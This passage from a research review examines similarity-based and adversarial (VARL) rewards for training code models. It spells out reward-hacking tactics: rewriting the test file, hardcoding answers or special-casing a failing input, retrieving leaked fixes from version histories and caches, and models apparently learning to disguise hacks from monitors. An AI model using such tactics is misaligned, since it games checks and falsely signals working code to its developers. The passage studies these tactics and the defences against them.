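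Wang and colleagues regard greater structural similarity to the reference solution as the main effect of the syntax-tree reward, and the extra problems solved as a possible secondary benefit. They don't interpret this similarity as better maintainability. When the references are synthetic, it doesn't necessarily mean the code is more human-like either.

The full method also increased the share of outputs that ran but gave wrong answers from 32.7% to 36.1%, probably because some programs that would have crashed now ran to the end. Programs that failed to parse, crashed or timed out fell from 22.5% to 13.6%. Similarity may not have contributed to the increase in wrong answers, but the remaining errors are of the same general kind as D's, which similarity measures detect poorly.

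Ouyang and colleagues' mixed rewards gave less consistent results. The runs in each of four pairs differed only in whether the reward included similarity. Each cell shows the percentage of problems solved after training without similarity, then with it.

| Model | Other rewards | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder | Tests, format, syntax | 53.0 → 49.6 | 57.9 → 55.8 | 10.7 → 8.4 |
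| DiffuCoder | Tests, format, syntax, static checking | 54.1 → 53.9 | 60.1 → 59.3 | 10.8 → 9.9 |
| Dream-Coder | Tests, format, syntax | 67.1 → 70.9 | 61.0 → 62.5 | 9.3 → 9.3 |
| Dream-Coder | Tests, format, syntax, static checking | 70.3 → 66.5 | 60.8 → 62.0 | 3.9 → 11.1 |

Adding similarity to the reward made DiffuCoder worse in all six comparisons. Dream-Coder improved in four, stayed the same in one and got worse in one. Ouyang and colleagues found that the total reward rose as they added more terms, mostly because the policy could easily satisfy the new ones, while the test reward stayed low. They call this reward dominance, and recommend careful weighting, normalisation or gating to prevent it.

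### Rewarding small edits

A developer's patch can also indicate how large an edit should be, without being a text to imitate. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop models from changing more code than a task requires. In one example, a model asked to edit a function also renamed the variable `tmp_dir` to `td`. They had five models edit Rust functions that the same models had written. In 14 of 16 pairings, the four open-weight models made smaller changes to their own code than to code by other models, though only 7 of these differences were statistically significant.

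To measure the size of an edit, Zhong and colleagues count the changed characters c and the changed lines l, and calculate D = (c + 1)(l + 1). The reward compares the model's edit D<sub>m</sub> with the developer's edit D<sub>h</sub>:

$$R_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\, D_m / D_h}, \qquad R = R_{\text{sim}} \times R_{\text{exec}}$$

They set α to 0.33. The execution reward R<sub>exec</sub> gives 0.2 if the code builds, up to 0.4 for still passing the tests that the function passed before, and up to 0.4 for passing the tests it failed before.

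Zhong and colleagues call R<sub>sim</sub> a similarity reward, but it does not measure whether an edit's text resembles the developer's. An edit of the same size as the developer's scores 1/1.33, or 0.75, even if the two have no text in common. Smaller edits score higher. An edit with about half as many changed characters and lines has a D about a quarter of the developer's and scores 0.92, and an edit that changes nothing gets the highest score.

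The execution reward only partly makes up for this. An unchanged function builds and still passes its old tests, so it gets an execution reward of 0.6 and a total of almost 0.6. A correct edit the same size as the developer's gets a total of 0.75, but one that changes 50% more characters and lines gets only about 0.57, less than the unchanged function.

Zhong and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B on 355 tasks in which it edited code by Qwen3.5 35B A3B. They tested it on code by all five models. An edit size of 0 in the table is the smallest edit that any model in the comparison made on a task, and 1 is the largest.

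| Author of the original code | Edit size, before → after training | Passed all tests, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B A3B | 0.54 → 0.20 | 16.9% → 19.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.54 → 0.22 | 16.2% → 18.4% |
| Olmo3 7B | 0.47 → 0.21 | 24.1% → 20.3% |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 0.51 → 0.24 | 20.0% → 25.3% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.45 → 0.15 | 12.4% → 20.9% |

After training, the average edit size fell by more than half on this scale, and the model passed more tests on code from every source except itself. Telling the untrained model to change as little as possible had little effect, and average sizes stayed between 0.49 and 0.53. Zhong and colleagues didn't compare their method with training on the execution reward alone, so the size term may not be what raised the pass rates.

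The smaller edits weren't always better, since the trained model left the function unchanged in about 20% of its outputs. Zhong and colleagues found a smaller reduction in edit size on tasks that the model solved both before and after training, for example from 0.31 to 0.22 on Qwen's code. This is still good evidence that the model learned to avoid some unnecessary changes.

Training improved the result in one example task and worsened it in another. The first task only required a new branch for another processor architecture. The untrained model added the branch but also made up an invalid type definition, which broke the build, while the trained model added only the branch. The second task required updating a function after a type was renamed. The untrained model did this correctly, but the trained model kept the old return type.

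### One reference, many good solutions

The main objection to using one reference is that a programming task usually has many good solutions, and the reward penalises all but one of them. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of SWE-RL. Because their reward compares text rather than meaning, it may discourage the model from exploring other solutions that work equally well, such as B's loop in the running example.

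Some of this is intentional, because a reward for writing like an expert has to favour the expert's solution over others, many of which will be worse. But the reward doesn't distinguish worse solutions from those that are just different.

The reward can also make a good alternative worse. Suppose the policy always solves the problem with B's loop instead of the expert's line. The loops' similarity scores then differ only because of details that happen to overlap with the reference. For example, replacing B's last line, `return second`, with `return sorted((best, second))[-2]` needlessly complicates the code without changing the returned value, but it raises the difflib ratio on tokens from 0.04 to 0.33. If every loop in the group passes the tests, GRPO will reinforce the more complicated version.

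Despite this problem, SWE-RL and DHRCL both improved on their main measures, so training against one reference per task doesn't prevent a model from learning to solve more problems. But its solutions can become less varied as it does so, which the share of problems solved doesn't measure.

One way to avoid relying on a single reference is to score code by its best match among several, as Wang and colleagues do where they can. A pull request normally has only one merged patch, however. This reward also doesn't encourage the policy to learn more than one approach, because the policy can earn the full reward by always matching the reference closest to what it already writes.

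Gating and low weights only partly fix the problem. With a gated reward, B still ranks below a correct program that looks like the reference. A low weight doesn't help when every program in the group passes, because GRPO's normalisation cancels the weight and the clumsy loop keeps its full advantage.

Masud and colleagues in effect recommend both measures, since they want similarity to be an auxiliary signal wherever tests can run. They would use it to guide the policy when test results are too sparse to learn from. Where tests can't run, as with fragments of unfinished code, they accept similarity as a main reward but not as evidence that the code is correct. They also ask researchers to report how well the proxy's ranking agrees with the real outcome, and to measure what each part of the reward contributes. DHRCL's comparison with and without the syntax-tree reward measures that reward's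 contribution.

This advice fits the results fairly well. A similarity reward alone helped SWE-RL, whose training data came without a practical way to run tests. Adding a similarity reward to a test reward had small or inconsistent effects. But the advice is mainly about keeping wrong code from earning high rewards, and it doesn't make the similarity score any fairer to a correct program that takes a different approach.

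### Rewarding variety

A more direct reply is to reward variety as well. Duan, Fernandez and Lan (2026), in *KASER*, trained a model to predict the code that a particular student would write, including the student's mistakes. The reference is therefore the student's own submission, which is often wrong. Their reward adds up CodeBLEU similarity to that submission, the overlap between the errors in the two programs, and a diversity reward:

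$$R_{\text{div}}(y) = 1 - \max_{y' \neq y} \text{CodeBLEU}(y, y')$$

Here y′ stands for the other programs in the group of five. A program scores high if even the most similar of them is quite different from it.

The experiment offers some evidence that training against references reduces the variety of programs the model writes for the same problem. The table shows this variety as the average cosine distance between the programs' embeddings.

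| Training | FalconCode (Python) | CodeWorkout (Java) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.279 | 0.082 |
| Reinforcement learning without the diversity reward | 0.260 | 0.079 |
| Reinforcement learning with the diversity reward | 0.298 | 0.088 |

Without the diversity reward, reinforcement learning made the programs less varied than fine-tuning alone, though the difference for Java is within the noise. With the diversity reward, the programs became more varied and, surprisingly, more similar to the students' real submissions, with CodeBLEU rising from 0.640 to 0.668 on FalconCode and from 0.500 to 0.524 on CodeWorkout. Duan and colleagues credit the diversity reward with keeping the model from settling on a narrow range of programs.

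The formula also shows how a diversity reward can offset the penalty on unusual solutions. Suppose a group contains four copies of the reference solution and one copy of B, and let s be B's similarity to the reference. Each copy of the reference gets 1 for similarity and 0 for diversity. B gets s for similarity and 1 − s for diversity, which also adds up to 1, so the reward no longer favours the reference over B. If the group contained only one copy of the reference, that copy would earn more than 1, so the policy has an incentive to write the reference solution sometimes but not always.

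By the same calculation, C, the lookup table, would also get 1. Varied programs include incorrect ones, which are useful for simulating students but not for writing working software. For an ordinary code model, the diversity reward would have to be limited to correct programs. Even then, the policy could earn it with superficial differences, such as new variable names, which CodeBLEU partly counts as variety.

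### Solutions better than the expert's

None of these measures rewards the policy for writing a better solution than the expert's. Similarity is highest when a program matches the reference, so an improvement on the expert's code lowers the score just as a mistake would. For a very long list, B could be better because it goes through the values once without sorting them. Additional references help only if one of them already contains the improvement. Gating and low weights reduce the penalty at best, and a diversity reward gives B credit only for being different.

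CROCODIL is a partial exception because it scores an edit smaller than the developer's higher than one that matches it, so a model can improve on the developer in one respect. But an edit that is small because it leaves out part of the task scores just as high, and the formula penalises a larger edit that makes the code clearer.

This limitation probably matters more as models improve. When a policy writes much worse code than the expert, most of its departures from the reference are likely to be flaws, so discouraging them does little harm. But once the policy writes about as well as the expert, many of its departures will be reasonable alternatives or improvements.

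The reference solution may not be especially good. Wei and colleagues describe GitHub pull requests as quite noisy, and they designed their filters to keep as many good ones as possible, even if some bad ones got through. If a developer merged a hurried fix, SWE-RL gives higher rewards to patches that look more like it.

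## Learning what human code looks like from many examples

A reward based on one reference solution penalises good programs that differ from it. Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), a method from Damani and colleagues at MIT, instead rewards the policy when a second model can't distinguish its programs from human ones. VARL builds on generative adversarial networks, a 2014 technique in which one model produces samples and another learns to detect them.

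### One training step

VARL starts from two copies of the same language model. One is the policy, and the other becomes the discriminator, with an extra output layer that produces a single probability.

1. The policy writes eight answers to each of 128 prompts.
2. A test harness runs every answer and records whether it passes.
3. A function called the feature map, written φ, extracts the part of each answer that the discriminator should compare with the demonstrations.
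4. The discriminator estimates the probability q that this part comes from a demonstration.
5. GRPO updates the policy, with the test result times q as the reward.
6. The discriminator trains on demonstrations, labelled 1, and on passing answers from the policy, labelled 0.

The reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

$$r(x, y) = \mathbb{1}[T(y)=1]\; q(\phi(y), x)$$

This is the product form of a gated reward, so a failing program gets a reward of 0 no matter how human it looks. Damani and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does, so tiny differences in q have little effect.

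The last step separates VARL from the fixed scorers that a policy can learn to exploit. For example, if the policy starts wrapping every program in an unnecessary `main()` function, the discriminator can learn that this habit marks machine-written code, and programs with it then receive lower rewards.

VARL's objective can also include a KL penalty, but in the main experiments the team used it only for story writing, not for the two coding tasks.

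### How this differs from fine-tuning and from a single reference

Supervised fine-tuning also learns from many demonstrations, but unlike VARL, which scores the model's own output, it trains the model only on other people's text. Small errors can then build up when the model writes by itself. In a story-writing experiment by Damani and colleagues, the fine-tuned model lost coherence and got stuck in repetitive loops.

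VARL also works better than fine-tuning on demonstrations without reasoning. The human bug fixes in the main experiment contain only code, so fine-tuning on them gives the model no reasoning to imitate. Under VARL, the policy can reason at length before it answers because the feature map deletes the reasoning before the comparison.

The discriminator scores a bug fix using the problem statement, the buggy program and the candidate fix, but not the human fix for that program. Its score therefore depends on patterns learned from thousands of other fixes, and a loop like B isn't penalized just for differing from one expert's line.

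The data contain only one human fix for each buggy program, though, so the discriminator can learn the range of fixes people would write for a particular bug only by generalising from similar bugs. How well this works probably depends on how many similar bugs the data contain.

### Why the product favours the human distribution

Suppose that 60% of human solutions to the running example are one-liners like the reference and 40% are loops like B, while 90% of the policy's passing programs are one-liners and 10% are loops. For simplicity, the feature map records only whether a program is a one-liner or a loop. Let ρ(z) be the share of human solutions with feature z, and π(z) the share of the policy's passing programs with that feature.

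For each z, training pushes the discriminator to maximise ρ(z) log q + π(z) log(1 − q). Setting the derivative to zero gives the ideal discriminator:

$$q^*(z) = \frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z) + \pi(z)}$$

One-liners score 0.6/1.5 = 0.40, and loops score 0.4/0.5 = 0.80. A passing loop gets twice the reward of a passing one-liner because the policy writes too few loops, so training makes loops more common.

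If α is the policy's pass rate, its expected reward is

$$\alpha \sum_z \pi(z)\,\frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)} = \alpha\left[\frac12 - \frac14 \sum_z \frac{(\pi(z)-\rho(z))^2}{\pi(z)+\rho(z)}\right]$$

This follows because 4πρ = (π + ρ)² − (π − ρ)², and π(z) and ρ(z) each sum to 1 over z. The sum on the right, known as the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they do not overlap. The style factor in square brackets therefore ranges from 0 to 1/2 and is largest when the policy matches the human distribution. In the example, it is 0.5 − 0.24/4 = 0.44.

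For this result, π must be the distribution of the policy's passing outputs. Damani and colleagues use π for all of the policy's outputs in their proof, but then the pass rate doesn't factor out in general, because some styles of program pass more often than others. Their training procedure fits the corrected version, since they train the discriminator only on passing outputs.

Once the policy matches the human distribution, the ideal discriminator gives every program a score of 1/2. As training continues, the reward depends only on whether a program passes the tests.

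The formula also gives C a score of 0 if people never write lookup tables. But a program with D's bug scores above 1/2 if it passes the tests and people write such programs more often than the policy does.

Damani and colleagues describe style as secondary to correctness in this reward, and a program that passes does always earn more than one that fails. Across many programs, though, a policy can make up for lower correctness with better style. A policy that passes 60% of the time with a perfect style factor of 0.5 has the same expected reward as one that always passes with a style factor of 0.3.

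The derivation assumes that the discriminator is always up to date, but each actual policy update treats it as fixed. If a fixed discriminator gives loops a score of 0.80, the policy does best by writing only loops. After retraining on that policy, the ideal discriminator would give loops 0.29 and one-liners 1, and the policy would shift back toward one-liners. To avoid such cycles, VARL needs small policy updates, with the discriminator retrained between them.

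Damani and colleagues also considered other ways of turning q into a reward. A common choice is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). In the example, a passing one-liner would get log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, less than the 0 a failing program gets. Averaged over the policy's passing programs, this reward is never positive, so the policy could gain by failing more often. Two other options avoid negative rewards but have no upper limit, which makes the updates noisier. Using q itself avoids both problems.

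### Fixing bugs with human-sized edits

The main coding experiment used Python programs from RunBugRun, a collection of buggy competition programs and their fixes. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 22,000 examples and tested it on 500, with no coding problem appearing in both sets. They measured accuracy (the share of fixes that pass every test) and edit size (the number of tokens each fix inserted or deleted).

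VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the level reached by training on tests alone, and its edit sizes closely followed those of the human fixes. The model trained only on tests made very large edits and often rewrote programs from scratch, despite instructions in its prompt not to. With 500 test programs, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the gain over the starting model is much too large to be sampling noise.

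In one example, the program has two mistakes. It stores the result of Python's `.sort()`, which is always `None`, and it uses `^` instead of `**` to compute powers. The fine-tuned model corrected the powers but left the sorting bug. The model trained only on tests replaced the whole program with a different, incorrect method. The VARL model corrected both mistakes and kept the rest of the program's logic.

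Neither the discriminator's score nor the tests were enough alone. Fine-tuning and training on the discriminator's score without the tests both produced small edits but improved accuracy little. Damani and colleagues conclude that edit style is easier to learn from demonstrations than correctness. A demonstration shows how small an edit is but not why it works.

RunBugRun may make small edits look more typical of people than they are. For the original dataset, Prenner and Robbes (2023, *RunBugRun*) paired rejected and accepted submissions from the same person and kept only pairs that differed by fewer than six tokens. This excluded people who rewrote their programs. Damani and colleagues cite a 2026 edition, and the project's page describes a revised and extended version with over 700,000 pairs, up from 450,000, so the limit may have changed. If it still applies, VARL learned the edit size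 that the dataset's creators selected, which isn't necessarily the size that programmers prefer.

The experiment still shows that VARL can learn a property of the demonstrations that nobody wrote into the reward. The CROCODIL experiment made edits smaller with an explicit formula for edit size, but that formula also rewarded leaving the code unchanged. Under VARL, an unchanged program fails the tests and gets no reward.

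Edit size is also only one aspect of how closely code resembles human-written code. Damani and colleagues describe their measure in the conference abstract as distance to the human fixes, but in the full paper they measure distance from the buggy program. A model could change as many tokens as a person would and still choose different tokens, worse names or a clumsier condition. Competition programs are short, and usually nobody maintains them after the contest, so small edits to them are weak evidence about maintainability.

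### A task with editable tests

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a number puzzle to test for reward hacking. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 56 from 2, 29 and 54 with (54/2) + 29. The model receives one file for the solution and another that contains the test, and it returns both, so it can either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test to pass any answer.

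Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 15,000 of these puzzles and evaluated it on 800. They first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations, then applied VARL or ordinary reinforcement learning. The training reward came from running the model's solution against the test it returned, which it might have altered. For evaluation they used the original test, and they defined the hacking rate as the difference between the pass rates on the two tests.

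VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, close to the result of training directly on the original test, and the hacking rate was about 1%. The models trained on the altered tests without a discriminator hacked in over 96% of cases, both without a KL penalty and with penalties of β = 0.001 and β = 0.01.

However, OpenAI's o4-mini model, not a human, wrote the demonstrations, and 10% of them were hacks. The result shows that a discriminator can keep a policy close to mostly honest demonstrations, but it doesn't show that human coding style deters hacking.

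Hacking also rose briefly under VARL, around step 30 of roughly 117, then fell back to near zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator learned to recognise hacks as machine-written once they became common. The formula for the ideal discriminator is consistent with this and could also explain the initial rise. When hacks make up 2% of the policy's passing answers and 10% of the demonstrations, a hack scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.02), or 0.83, while an honest solution scores 0.48. When half of the passing answers are hacks, a hack scores 0.17 and an honest solution 0.64.

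By the same formula, hacking should have settled at about 10% of passing answers, as in the demonstrations, but it ended much lower. This may be because the discriminator also trains on old samples from the policy, so hacks from the early burst stay in its training data and keep the score for hacks low.

The evaluation may have a gap, because it runs the solution file that the model returned, and that file also contains the puzzle's numbers and target. A model could change the target to a number it can reach, which is how this same Qwen model cheated when Khalifa and colleagues trained it without demonstrations. Unless the evaluation restores the original numbers, it would count such answers as correct. This probably didn't happen often, because the model trained directly on the original test could have scored nearly 100% the same way, but its accuracy was only slightly higher than VARL's.

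Countdown-Code also has simpler defences. Every hack changes part of the files that should stay the same, so a file comparison can detect it. Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the demonstrations before fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and true accuracy reached about 78%. Clean demonstrations might not have been enough for the 3-billion-parameter model that Damani and colleagues used, since it was one of two models out of eight that learned to hack without any fine-tuning.

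### Why the KL penalty failed

According to Damani and colleagues, the KL penalty failed because it adds up differences in the probabilities of individual tokens, and a hacked answer can reuse most of the tokens and local patterns that the earlier model would write. The discriminator gives one score to the whole answer, so a single altered function can lower that score.

The KL penalties tested were also weak. Suppose the fine-tuned model hacks in 1% of its answers. A policy that always hacks can then have a KL divergence from that model as low as log 100, or 4.6. At β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.046, while the test reward rises from about 0.2 to 1. A much larger β might have prevented the hacking, but it would also have made it harder to learn to solve the puzzles.

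The stories show this tradeoff more directly. Their main reward came from a language model that compared each story with a human-written one. A stronger KL penalty kept the stories closer to human writing but limited the gain in quality. Even with the strongest penalty, the stories were less human-like than VARL's.

### Adding the rewards instead of multiplying them

Damani and colleagues also tried adding the discriminator's score to the test result instead of multiplying the two. The choice made little difference on bug fixing, but multiplying worked much better on Countdown-Code. The table shows why, assuming the discriminator scores honest answers 0.5 and hacks 0.

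| Answer | Test result × q | Test result + q |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hack | 0 | 1 |

If the discriminator's score is added to the task reward, a hack still earns more than an honest attempt that fails, even when the discriminator recognises the hack with certainty. Most honest attempts fail early in training, so adding the two encourages hacking. Multiplying them gives such a hack no reward.

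Cheating is harder in bug fixing. The discriminator favours small edits whether or not they work, but making small edits doesn't conflict with passing the tests. The comparison weighted both rewards equally, so a different weight might have narrowed the gap on Countdown-Code. Multiplying the rewards, however, involves no weight to tune.

### Choosing what the discriminator compares

The feature map determines which properties the policy is rewarded for imitating. For bug fixing, Damani and colleagues removed only the reasoning and passed the complete program to the discriminator. The discriminator could therefore respond to names, comments and layout as well as edit size, which it couldn't have done with normalised syntax trees.

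Giving the discriminator the full output also has a risk. In the story experiment, a discriminator that received full stories relied heavily on their length. The policy's stories then swung between longer and shorter, and their quality scores were lower. Training was more stable when the discriminator instead received a short description, written by another language model, of each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality.

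With these descriptions, VARL raised the share of stories that a judge preferred to human ones from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's preferences alone did slightly better, but over half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. VARL's stories stayed much closer to the human mix of tones.

The team compared feature maps only on stories. A code discriminator could similarly rely on length, or on even less relevant features such as blank lines or the spacing around operators. The policy could learn to imitate these features without writing more readable code. Running both sets of programs through an automatic formatter first would remove some of these cues.

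### Keeping training stable

A discriminator can also become too good. If it identifies every program by the policy correctly and with certainty, each one receives a reward close to 0 and the policy has little to learn from. Damani and colleagues therefore update the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest answers is below 80%. They also train it for 20 steps before the policy begins to train. Half of the policy samples it trains on are recent and half come from the whole run so far, which makes it less likely to lose the ability to recognize earlier patterns that the policy could return to. Damani and colleagues still list instability as one of the method's main remaining problems.

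The opposite problem arises when the policy becomes hard to distinguish from the expert. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained models on expert answers without any tests. In their first design, a critic classified each answer as the expert's or the policy's, and the policy received a reward of 1 if its answer was classified as the expert's. As the policy improved, the critic's verdicts approached random guesses, so the rewards became mostly noise and training grew unstable. They solved this by showing the critic both answers to the same question and allowing a tie as a verdict.

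This should affect VARL less, because it uses the discriminator's probability as the reward instead of a randomly drawn verdict. A discriminator that can't distinguish human-written code from generated code gives every program about 0.5, which adds little noise, and the policy can still learn from the tests.

Cai and colleagues' critic did teach correctness without tests. On a number puzzle like Countdown, their method beat the best alternative without tests by 13.7 percentage points. VARL's discriminator could not teach correctness by itself, possibly because it outputs a probability directly, whereas the critic reasons first and can compare the answer with an expert's. For code, however, comparing with one expert answer could bring back the bias against unusual solutions that VARL is meant to reduce.

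### The same mechanism in music

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) used a discriminator in much the same way for music. They trained a policy to play chords along with a live melody without knowing which notes come next. The main reward measured how well the chords fit the melody. With this reward alone, the policy learned to repeat a few safe chords. They then trained a discriminator to tell the policy's chord sequences from those in real songs, and added its score to the reward.

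In the table, harmony is the share of the time the melody note belongs to the current chord. The diversity score is roughly the number of distinct chord patterns the system uses.

| Training | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

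The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. The gain persisted when Wu and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds. Both versions had a KL penalty, which hadn't prevented repetitive output. Twelve experienced musicians played with the system and rated it higher for speed of adaptation and sense of control than an earlier system without a discriminator. The earlier system was also trained on less varied data, so the discriminator may not explain the whole difference.

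When the discriminator received the melody along with the chords, diversity fell to 23.5 and harmony to 0.467. Wu and colleagues suspect that the extra information made particular songs easier to memorise. A discriminator for code that receives the full problem statement could have the same weakness if the training set is small.

Doubling the weight of the discriminator's score reduced harmony to 0.456 and didn't increase diversity. The reward also included penalties for breaking simple rules, such as repeating a chord too many times. When Wu and colleagues removed these penalties but kept the discriminator, the policy learned to exploit the remaining rewards with invalid chord sequences. Their discriminator reward is −log(1 − q), which is never below 0. A sequence that the discriminator rejects therefore loses only a bonus and still gets its full reward for fitting the melody, much like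 a hack under VARL's additive reward.

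## Whether similarity to human code deters reward hacking

A lookup table that passes the tests earns as much test reward as a correct program. In theory, a similarity reward makes the table less profitable, because an expert wouldn't write the program that way. This argument depends on four premises:

1. Hacks look unlike the reference solution under the chosen measure.
2. Similarity counts for enough to outweigh what a hack earns from the tests.
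3. The policy can't game the similarity measure itself.
4. The reference solution is sound, and the policy can't get hold of it.

All four can hold for a small puzzle with a well-chosen measure. They are much less secure for an agent that repairs real software.

### Hacks that resemble the reference

The lookup table in C supports the argument, since its tree edit similarity to the reference is only 0.32. But the policy can hardcode answers in other ways. It can write something close to the reference, bug included, and add a special case for the test that the bug would fail. Program E does this to D:

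```python
# E
def second_largest(xs):
    if xs == [5, 5, 3]:
        return 3
    return sorted(xs)[-2]
```

E passes all four tests when the fourth is [5, 5, 3], but it still returns the wrong answer for every other list in which the largest value occurs more than once. On the simplified trees, E scores 0.59, and B, the correct loop, scores 0.27. If a group consists of A, B and E, all three programs pass, so the update depends only on similarity. GRPO gives A an advantage of +1.27, E −0.09 and B −1.18, so it discourages the correct loop far more than the hack.

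In a longer program, a special case barely affects the score. Suppose the reference has a tree of 40 nodes, and the policy's program has the same tree plus `if n == 7: return 12`. In simplified form, this adds six nodes: `if`, `==`, the variable, `return` and two numbers. The trees have 40 and 46 nodes, so the similarity is 1 − 6/86, or 0.93. The rest of the program can still be faulty despite this score, because the normalisation that Wang and colleagues use hides most wrong constants.

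An honest program that solves the problem differently might have 45 nodes and a tree edit distance of 50 from the reference. It would score 1 − 50/85, or 0.41, less than half the hack's score.

Even strong language models miss many hacks, though they should do better than a scorer that doesn't understand the code. Deshpande and colleagues tested this with TRACE, a benchmark of 517 coding sessions, 268 of which contain a hack. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the sessions, and software engineers checked them. Detectors were scored by macro F1, which takes both missed hacks and false alarms into account. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Detectors also did better when more of the sessions they compared contained no hacks.

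The models in that January 2026 test had more trouble with hacks that depend on the meaning of the code than with hacks visible in its syntax. Text and tree measures respond only to syntax, so they probably do even worse than the models on hacks that depend on meaning.

A discriminator has an advantage here because it can learn that people rarely write special cases for single inputs. Damani and colleagues trained one that held reward hacking to about 1% on the Countdown puzzles.

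### When hacking is the only way to pass

Whether a similarity reward deters a hack depends on what else the policy can write. If it can also write a correct program that resembles the reference, even a small weight on similarity favours that program over a lookup table. On a hard problem, however, the choice may be between a hack that passes the tests and a genuine attempt that fails them, and the attempt's advantage in similarity would then have to outweigh the hack's test reward.

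Suppose the policy adds a fourth entry to the table in C, so that it passes all four tests. The longer table has a similarity of 0.28. D is an honest mistake that fails the fourth test and has a similarity of 0.89. With pass/fail scoring and an additive reward, D earns more than the table only if

$$w > \frac{1}{0.89 - 0.28} \approx 1.64$$

But B, the correct loop, earns more than D, the honest mistake, only if w is below 1.61. No value of w gives the correct loop a higher reward than the honest mistake and the honest mistake a higher reward than the lookup table. The same conflict arises whenever a hack resembles the reference at least as closely as an unusual correct program does. Partial credit doesn't help, because it lowers both limits by the same factor.

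If developers keep w below 1 so that passing programs always outrank failing ones, a reward hack that passes will also outrank every honest attempt that fails.

A gated reward has the same effect, since it gives 0 to every program that fails. In the product form, a hack with similarity s earns s. Suppose one program in a group of eight is such a hack and the other seven fail. The mean reward is s/8 and the standard deviation is √7 × s/8, so the hack's advantage under GRPO is

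$$\frac{s - s/8}{\sqrt{7}\,s/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

The similarity score s cancels out, so a hack that looks nothing like the reference (s = 0.01) gets the same reinforcement as one that closely resembles it (s = 0.9).

Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantage is 7s/8, where s is the score the measure gives the hack, so it is tiny if s is near 0. Damani and colleagues omit the division, and their discriminator can give scores near 0. Tree edit similarity is less suitable because its scores are seldom near 0.

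### Disguised hacks

Policies can learn to exploit fixed scorers, as happened in the chat experiment with a small reward model. When the tests are also weak, a similarity reward can change which hack gets the highest reward. Under the product form, the extended lookup table gets a reward of 0.28 and E gets 0.59. Both programs are wrong, but training favours E. Most reviewers would spot a table of answers at once, but they could easily overlook a two-line special case like E's in a long function.

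A similarity reward could therefore make obvious hacks rarer without reducing the total number of hacks. Developers who checked only for obvious hacks would wrongly conclude that the reward had worked.

A related kind of training provides some evidence that models may learn to disguise reward hacks. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of defences against reward hacking posted on LessWrong, trained a model with monitors, which are separate systems that flag suspected hacks. In the runs where hacking still became widespread, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one run, the model's answers grew much longer, and the monitor was less accurate on long answers. In another, unnecessary comments and false explanations of the code seemed to become more common. These were only a few runs, and the evidence of deliberate-looking evasion is described as preliminary.

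### Leaked solutions

A policy that writes a program from a single prompt has to derive the solution or reproduce a memorized one, but an agent that can run commands and install software may be able to find the reference solution.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's technical report on a family of models, describes copied fixes as a recurring problem in training agents to repair existing projects. The training bugs are often old, so their fixes are already public. Agents looked for these fixes in newer releases of the software, the project's online code and discussions of the bug. A copied patch passes the tests even though the agent hasn't diagnosed the bug.

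*MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents recovered reference code from version histories, leftover build files and cached copies. In one early run, they did this in 12.33% of all attempts at CodeWorld tasks, which ask for complete new features, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a positive reward.

Copying was therefore over three times as common among the rewarded attempts as among all attempts. One would expect this if honest success was rare. When the team screened the tasks with another model, that model failed all eight attempts on about 83% of the usable tasks.

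A similarity reward makes this problem worse because it rewards the policy more for finding the published fix than for writing its own. Suppose all eight attempts at a task pass the tests. One is a copy of the published fix, with a similarity of 1, and the other seven are the policy's own repairs, each with a similarity of 0.4. With the test reward alone, every advantage is 0. If the developer adds similarity with any positive weight, GRPO gives the copy an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other repairs −0.38. Training then encourages the policy to look for the published fix and discourages it from writing its own.

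If similarity replaces the test reward, as it did in SWE-RL, an exact copy of the human fix always earns the maximum. The SWE-RL model couldn't search for that fix, because it received the issue and the files in a single prompt. But it could have memorized some fixes during its earlier training on public code, and a similarity reward would encourage reproducing them.

To prevent leaks, the MiMo team removed build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and caches that could reveal a solution, and deleted all version history after the task's starting point. They blocked network access to published fixes and told the agents not to retrieve existing solutions. They also gave the model examples of its own earlier hacks, rewritten so that the model recognises the faulty reasoning and returns to the task.

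Before training, a separate "hack agent" searched the prepared environments for remaining leaks and found many that the team had never seen in training. The team fixed them and reran the agent until it could find no successful exploit. During training, confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts, not counting any the audits missed. At about 25,000 attempts per training step, a rate of 1% would still mean 250 hacks per step.

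Zhang and colleagues removed similar traces from their environments. They also isolated the test files and restored them before scoring, so an agent's changes to them couldn't affect the result. Neither team's cleaning can remove a fix the model memorised before reinforcement learning began.

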